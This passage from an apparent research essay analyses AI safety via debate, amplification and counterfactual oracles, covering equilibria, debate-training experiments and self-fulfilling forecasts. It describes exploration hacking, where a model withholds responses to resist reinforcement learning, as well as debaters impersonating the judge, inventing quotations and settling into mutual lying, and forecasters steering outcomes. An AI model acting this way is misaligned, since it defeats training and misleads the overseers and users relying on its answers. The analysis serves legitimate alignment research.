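The policy gradient toward honesty is about 25 times smaller when a debater has a 1% probability of arguing honestly than when it has a 50% probability. A debater that starts at 0.1% takes about nine times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 1%. A debater that starts at zero stays there, even if honesty is a dominant strategy.

A capable model might do this on purpose through exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain responses so that training won't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues give the example of debaters that never use some good counterarguments because they don't want people to know about them. The reward then levels off as it would in an equilibrium, but a better policy exists, so the bound on wrong answers no longer applies. Continued training doesn't fix this, because it rewards only the responses the model tries.

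Competition gives some protection, because Bob loses reward if he never uses a refutation that would win. A separate network playing Bob, without the tendency to avoid that refutation, would probably discover it. But when one network plays both roles, the same tendency can affect both sides of the debate.

A safety case therefore needs exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up substantial reward. Nobody knows how to obtain robust ones yet. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob. If Alice's reward hardly falls, this is evidence that she has explored properly, but only if Bob searches well. Another idea is to draw many samples from a trusted model and check whether any earns more reward. If the trusted model finds a winning refutation in 0.1% of attempts, 1,000 attempts will include at least one about 63% of the time. The test is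 uninformative if the trusted model is too weak to find the refutation.

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform selectively and found that these models could resist later reinforcement learning. This suggests that sufficiently capable models could resist training in this way.

### Debate training in 2026

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what happens when debaters train against each other at length. They used competition-style maths problems because they could check the answers, but they didn't use the correct answers in debate training. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model played both debaters, Alice and Bob. The judge, a frozen copy of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes that accepted her answer, and Bob's was the remaining share.

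For comparison, they trained Alice alone against the same judge, and also with an answer key in place of the judge.

| Source of Alice's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| **Judge, without Bob** | 72.6% |
| **Judge, with Bob's critique** | 74.7% |
| **Answer key** | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues ran debate only four times, with slightly different settings, and the judge alone three times, and they warn that their statistics overstate how certain the difference is.

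Including Bob helped more later in training. Without him, Alice learned to exploit the judge, for example by adding comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters because developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

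Kenton and colleagues tested whether the debaters had settled by having them debate slightly earlier and later versions of each other. A player caught in a cycle like the one in matching pennies keeps doing better against recent opponents. Alice improved in this way until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob until about 25%. After that, neither showed consistent progress, and no clear cycles appeared. We would expect these results near an equilibrium, but also if both debaters had stopped exploring. Training a new Bob against the final Alice would be a stronger test.

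Training led to similar behavior from different starting prompts. When a prompt told Alice to give wrong answers, training overrode it, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as before. Bob learned the same aggressive style whether his prompt told him to be an honest broker or to argue against Alice. But changing the prompt is a mild test of whether the starting point matters, since a model with deep-seated dishonest habits might not abandon them so easily.

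The debate worked only because the researchers limited the length of Bob's critiques. In early trials without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. The limits of 50 to 150 words kept the game balanced but left Bob less room to explain subtle errors.

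They also weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning. Alice's accuracy then held up best when she could reply to Bob's critique, although both debaters began to bluster. Bob invented quotations from her solutions, and Alice responded with accusations and text in capital letters.

It is less clear how much Bob's own training contributes. In early trials, a frozen Bob brought no improvement over the judge alone, which suggests that he has to learn alongside Alice. But Kenton and colleagues also cite a study by Gould and others that imitated training by generating many arguments and keeping the most successful. Adding a critic improved accuracy in that study, but optimising it added little. They describe another recent experiment, by Wells and others, in which reinforcement learning made solutions more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

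### Debaters who were only prompted

Most experiments with language models use debaters that follow instructions but have not been trained on the debate game. These experiments measure whether debate helps a judge at the start of training, and provide little evidence about where training would lead.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. One copy of the stronger model proposed an answer and another could agree or disagree. The paper compared this with consultancy, in which only the proposer argues. It scored judges from 0 to 100 on how well they recognised both correct and incorrect answers. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no difference for the other two.

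Critiques helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. With prompted debaters, replies after the first critique made no measurable difference. They may still be useful in training, since they helped a weak judge in the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues.

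People may benefit more from debate than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about unfamiliar technology. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single consultant left it at about 50%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

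These results continue work that began before models could argue well. According to Elasky and colleagues, Michael and others (2023) and Khan and others (2024) found that debate helped judges who couldn't see the text under discussion by revealing evidence from it. Kenton and others (2024) found smaller gains on tasks where the judge could see everything.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters through self-play, an early exception to the usual practice of prompting them, and reports that this raised judges' accuracy by 4 percentage points. It tracked the debaters' skill by their win rate against other versions from the same training run. These win rates show which version is stronger, but a debater can beat all its predecessors and still be far from equilibrium if none of them tried the argument that would defeat it.

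## Ranking debate and amplification against single-agent schemes

Debate and amplification take more effort than training one system on human verdicts, so they are worth using only if they give better answers. That can depend on which of their equilibria we compare with the single-agent scheme. Some single-agent schemes also have several solutions, so a single-agent scheme can't always serve as a fixed baseline.

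### Schemes with one agent

In supervised question answering, a system earns reward when its answer matches a label that someone produced independently, so the answer can't affect the label. Everitt and colleagues point out that once the trained system is in use, it keeps acting as if its answers can't affect the label, whether or not that is still true.

In reward modelling, an agent takes a series of actions and people give feedback on them, for example by saying which of two attempts they prefer. A second model learns from this feedback and supplies the reward:

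reward at step i = M(state at step i, given the feedback from steps 1 to i − 1)

The agent's early actions affect the feedback, which then affects the later rewards. A recursive version lets earlier agents help people give feedback. Everitt and colleagues treat those agents as part of the feedback process, as they do for amplification.

When a single agent has no opponent, we only need to find the policy with the highest expected reward, but several policies may tie. If the reward model gives the same score to a true answer and a false one, the agent has no reason to prefer the truth. Debaters also have no reason to prefer it if the judge finds both answers equally persuasive.

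### Forecasts that come true because people believe them

Another kind of multiplicity arises when people act on the answer. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that forecasts stock prices and is rewarded only for accuracy. If people trust the system and it predicts that a stock will be worthless in a week, the forecast may bankrupt the company, and the system then earns full reward. A forecast of 50 dollars might also have come true and earned the same reward. Every self-fulfilling price is therefore optimal for the system.

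Ties are less common when the system forecasts a probability. In Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability p, the actual probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

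The self-fulfilling forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. Suppose the AI earns the quadratic score, which is

2 × (probability it gave to what happened) − p² − (1 − p)²

A forecaster that can't influence the outcome does best under this rule by reporting what it believes. The table shows what happens when the forecast does influence the outcome.

| Forecast | Actual chance of a bank run | Expected score |
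|---|---|---|
| **3%** | 8% | 0.844 |
| **10%** | 10% | 0.820 |
| **60%** | 60% | 0.520 |
| **90%** | 90% | 0.820 |
| **100%** | 95% | 0.892 |

The highest-scoring forecast is that a bank run is certain. This isn't quite accurate, but it scores well because it makes the outcome more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never self-fulfilling unless it is 0% or 100%. For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed score can bring the highest-scoring forecast as close as we like to a self-fulfilling one, but it then favours either the highest or the lowest self-fulfilling value.

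Training can also treat the current chance of a bank run as given, move the forecast towards it, and repeat. This ends at a self-fulfilling forecast that depends on the starting point. Here it ends at 10% from any start below 60%, and at 90% from any start above that. A forecaster that allows for its influence is a Stackelberg leader with the readers as followers, while one that takes the readers' behaviour as given settles where neither side would change, as in a Nash equilibrium.

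Even a scheme with one trained system may need a rule for choosing between solutions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) leaves the choice to a separate system that follows explicit, audited criteria. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, proposes reporting a range instead of one value. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and a forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would be self-fulfilling. Suppose the chance is 40% if the forecaster says nothing, and repeated updating from there leads down to 10%. Under certain conditions, Heitzig's rule then reports 10% to 40%. Another version treats all self-fulfilling values alike and reports 10% to 90%. Neither version leaves the forecaster a choice, but the designers still have to choose between the two.

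### An oracle that earns reward only when nobody reads its answer

The counterfactual oracle removes the influence of the answer on the reward. In the design by Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, a machine occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. Otherwise people read the answer and the oracle earns nothing:

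reward = score if nobody reads the answer, and 0 if somebody does

The oracle's best answer is the outcome it predicts if nobody reads the answer. That outcome doesn't depend on the answer, so with a suitable score there is exactly one best answer.

However, this answer may be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise have made 6, the network learned to forecast 6, and the company made 7.8 when people read the forecast. A forecast of 10.5 would have been self-fulfilling. During training, the error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but the error on forecasts that people read did not. By the formula, those forecasts are 23% below the actual profit, except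 for the company that makes nothing.

Heitzig objects that the oracle describes the wrong world, because anyone who asks a question already knows that they will read the answer. This objection is strong for the founder, who wants to know what will happen to her company, but weaker for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. For that purpose, it helps to know what would happen if nobody received the warning. The paper also describes a variant that hides answers only inside the system's planning model, so people can read every real answer.

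A second oracle can undo the design if people ask it the same question after the machine hides the first oracle's answer. If the first oracle expects this, it will predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking again.

The oracle also needs an outcome that someone can check. It can predict a medical treatment's success only if people test the treatment when the oracle's answer is hidden. It therefore doesn't help with how to have a healthy climate in a hundred years, one of the questions that debate and amplification are meant to answer.

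### Three ways to rank

When a scheme has several equilibria, its accuracy is a set of values. We can compare two such sets in at least three ways:

- **By the best equilibrium.** The scheme with the higher maximum accuracy ranks first. This makes sense if designers can steer training to the equilibrium they want.
- **By the worst equilibrium.** The scheme with the higher minimum accuracy ranks first. This makes sense if designers need a guarantee.
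- **Only when every equilibrium agrees.** One scheme ranks above another if its lowest accuracy is higher than the other's highest. If neither scheme meets this condition, there is no ranking.

The first two rules are similar to standard measures of efficiency in game theory. Penna (2015) explains in *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics* that the price of anarchy compares the worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome, and the price of stability compares the best equilibrium with that same outcome. The third rule uses a claim about every equilibrium, of the kind Hammond and colleagues made precise for the hiring game.

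The rules can disagree even in simple cases. Suppose debate has equilibria with accuracies ranging from 0.7 to 1, and a single-agent scheme has equilibria with accuracies of 0.5 and 0.9. Debate ranks higher whether we compare the best equilibria or the worst. The third rule gives no ranking, because debate might end up at 0.7 and the single agent at 0.9.

### The comparison

Suppose a judge working alone is right 70% of the time. A single agent learns to copy this judge's verdicts, so its accuracy is also 70%. The table compares this baseline with the main cases from earlier sections. "Above" means debate or amplification ranks above the single agent.

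| | Accuracy in equilibrium | By the best | By the worst | Only if all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Debate, fixed judge who favours the truth** | 1 | Above | Above | Above |
| **Debate, fixed judge equally persuaded by truth and lie** | 0 to 1 | Above | Below | No ranking |
| **Debate with a reward for agreement** | 0 or 1 | Above | Below | No ranking |
| **Judge rewarded for accuracy, nobody commits first** | 0.7 to 1 | Above | Equal | No ranking |
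| **The same judge commits first, with a sound and complete protocol** | 1 | Above | Above | Above |
| **The prover commits first** | 0.7 | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| **Amplification, all questions lead to ones a person can answer** | One value | Depends on the value | Depends on the value | Depends on the value |
| **Amplification, circular questions** | 0 or 1 | Above | Below | No ranking |

The ranking reverses between the best and the worst equilibrium in three rows: debate before a tied judge, debate that rewards agreement, and circular amplification. The row for debate that rewards agreement lists only the pure equilibria. When the truth beats the lie 80% of the time, the mixed equilibrium has an accuracy of about 0.3, also below the baseline.

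In the three rows with an optimising judge, the ranking depends on the order of commitment. It drops from "above" to "equal" when the prover commits first instead of the judge. When nobody commits first, the worst equilibrium only matches the baseline, and it can't be lower because the judge can always ignore the prover. The baseline is the same judge working alone. If a better single-agent scheme were right 80% of the time, the worst equilibrium would fall below that scheme.

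Amplification that ends in answerable questions has only one value, so all three rules produce the same ranking. But small training errors can change that ranking. In the shuffle task, when each answer was 99% accurate, the hardest answers were 73% accurate, just above the baseline. At 98.8%, they would be 69% accurate, just below it. A poor decomposition can lower the value further, however well the system learns.

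The baseline also depends on an assumption, that the single agent is a faithful copy of the judge. If the agent instead learned to maximize its score from a reward model that rated true and false answers equally, its accuracy could be anything from 0 to 1. Debate before a tied judge would then be no worse than the single agent, whether the two are compared by their best or their worst equilibria.

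Accuracy is also the wrong measure for self-fulfilling forecasts. Forecasts that a stock will fall to zero or trade at 50 dollars can both be perfectly accurate, but the forecast of zero ruins the company. To compare schemes on such questions, we would have to compare the outcomes they cause.

### What random checks would change

In each of the three rows where the ranking reverses, a false answer can earn as much as a true one because the reward depends on a judge's impression or on a match with another answer, rather than directly on the truth. Suppose people could establish the truth for a random share c of questions, and the systems couldn't tell which ones. We can work out how large c must be to remove the bad equilibria.

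**The tied judge.** When people check a question, the truth always beats the lie. Otherwise it wins half the time. Its overall chance of winning is therefore

c + (1 − c)/2 = ½ + c/2

This is above one half for any positive c, so telling the truth becomes strictly dominant. But with checks on 5% of questions, the advantage is only 2.5 percentage points. Training that gets only within 2.5 points of equilibrium could still produce two liars.

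**The reward for agreement.** Suppose that a checked answer earns 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. If both debaters lie, each gets 1 − c. A debater who switches to the truth gets

c + 0.8(1 − c) = 0.8 + 0.2c

The lying equilibrium disappears once c exceeds one sixth. Below that, lying together is still a strict equilibrium, and the checks only make it less attractive.

In circular amplification, any positive share of checks, c, leaves a single fixed point, but training errors grow in proportion to 1/c, as in the example of Ann and Ben.

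The counterfactual oracle works on the same principle, since it earns reward only when its answer is hidden and the outcome decides its score. However, the equilibrium in which the judge ignores the prover is removed by changing the order of commitment, not by adding checks, because that judge already earns reward for the truth on every training question.

Checks of this kind require questions that people can settle with some effort. If the systems can recognise which questions nobody will ever check, they may lie about those while answering the others honestly.

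### Verdicts that hold under every solution concept

Whether a system tells the truth depends on the equilibrium, but some conclusions about its incentives follow from the graph alone. The path test from *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, applies to debate and the other schemes if we consider one decision at a time. The table lists what an agent might have a reason to influence under each scheme.

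| | What the agent could influence to earn more |
|---|---|
| **Supervised question answering, independent labels** | Only its own answer |
| **Forecasts that people act on** | The outcome |
| **Counterfactual oracle** | Only its own answer |
| **Reward modelling** | The feedback that trains the reward model |
| **Debate** | The judge's verdict |
| **Amplification, earlier systems already finished** | Only its own answer |
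| **Amplification with a shared reward** | The answers of later systems |

A missing path rules out the incentive under any solution concept and in any equilibrium, but a path shows only that the incentive is possible, not how strong it is. We therefore can't use the graph to rank debate above or below reward modelling. In both schemes, an agent can gain by influencing what people think of its work.

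Amplification with finished predecessors ranks above debate at avoiding any incentive to influence the judge, whichever equilibrium we consider, because the newest system can't affect its own target. It also doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer. Supervised question answering and the counterfactual oracle also keep the system from affecting its target, but they need a correct label or an observable outcome. This ranking doesn't measure accuracy, since the target may be wrong. It holds only if the earlier systems are finished. If a system answers its own sub-questions, its answers influence its later targets, and a system that cared about later rewards could exploit this.

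### Should the worst equilibrium decide?

Developers may not be able to tell which equilibrium they have reached, which is one reason to judge a scheme by its worst equilibrium. Two liars earn as much as two honest debaters, whether the debate rewards agreement or has a tied judge. The training results therefore look the same, and on questions that people can't check, developers can't tell the difference from the answers either.

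Heitzig also argues that if a capable system can choose between several self-consistent answers, it could use that choice to bring about results it prefers. A designer who expects this can't treat the bad equilibrium as an unlikely accident.

The main objection is that training doesn't pick equilibria at random, and some of them are hard to reach. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2014) weights each equilibrium by the share of starting points from which learning leads to it. In its model of learning, a strategy becomes more common when it does better than average. In one example, two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. They get 5 each if both hunt the stag and 2 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 4. From random starting points, the hunters end up hunting hares 74%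 of the time, although both would get more by hunting the stag together.

We can apply this method to the debate that rewards agreement. If the truth beats the lie with probability 0.8, about 89% of starting points lead to honesty, so average accuracy is about 0.89, above the baseline of 0.7. If the probability is 0.4, only about 36% do, and average accuracy falls below the baseline to about 0.36. Panageas and Piliouras mention later work that used the same measure for peer prediction, in which people earn money according to how their reports compare with other people's. In that work, truthful reporting was much more robust under recent designs than under earlier ones.

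*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp et al., 2026) makes a stronger objection to worst-case rankings. In several standard examples of games where players compete for shared resources, such as roads, the worst equilibria exist only because players are exactly indifferent between a good option and a bad one. Learning moves away from these equilibria from almost every starting point, so the worst case is far worse than the outcomes learning produces.

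This objection works well for the equilibrium in which the judge ignores the prover. That equilibrium also depends on indifference, and in the toy game that Anil and colleagues analysed, training moved away from it and reached the good protocol. The objection doesn't work for the equilibrium in which both debaters lie, because each would lose by switching to the truth. Piliouras and colleagues acknowledge that strict equilibria like this one normally attract learning dynamics.

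Even a strict equilibrium can be hard to reach, though. Suppose the truth beats the lie with probability 0.8, and matching answers get a reward of 0.81. Lying together is then barely a strict equilibrium. If one network plays both debaters, training leads to it only if the network starts out telling the truth less than 1.6% of the time. If matching answers get a reward of 1, that threshold rises to 20%. A designer who judged the two versions by their worst equilibrium would rank them equally, because both debaters lie in each.

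These thresholds also show the weakness of averaging over random starting points. A language model's starting point depends on its earlier training, which may make it truthful on easy questions but wrong on nearly all questions where a popular falsehood sounds right. On those questions, it could start below the threshold and end up lying every time, even if 89% of all possible starting points lead to honesty.

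Training can also produce results worse than the worst equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues describe games with many players in which strong reactions to delays make learning chaotic. The average delay can then reach 2ᵖ times the lowest possible average, where p measures how steeply delays grow with traffic. In the worst equilibrium, this ratio grows only about as fast as p/ln p. Similarly, in the rock-paper-scissors debate, training that stops at a bad point in its cycle can leave accuracy far below that of the only equilibrium.
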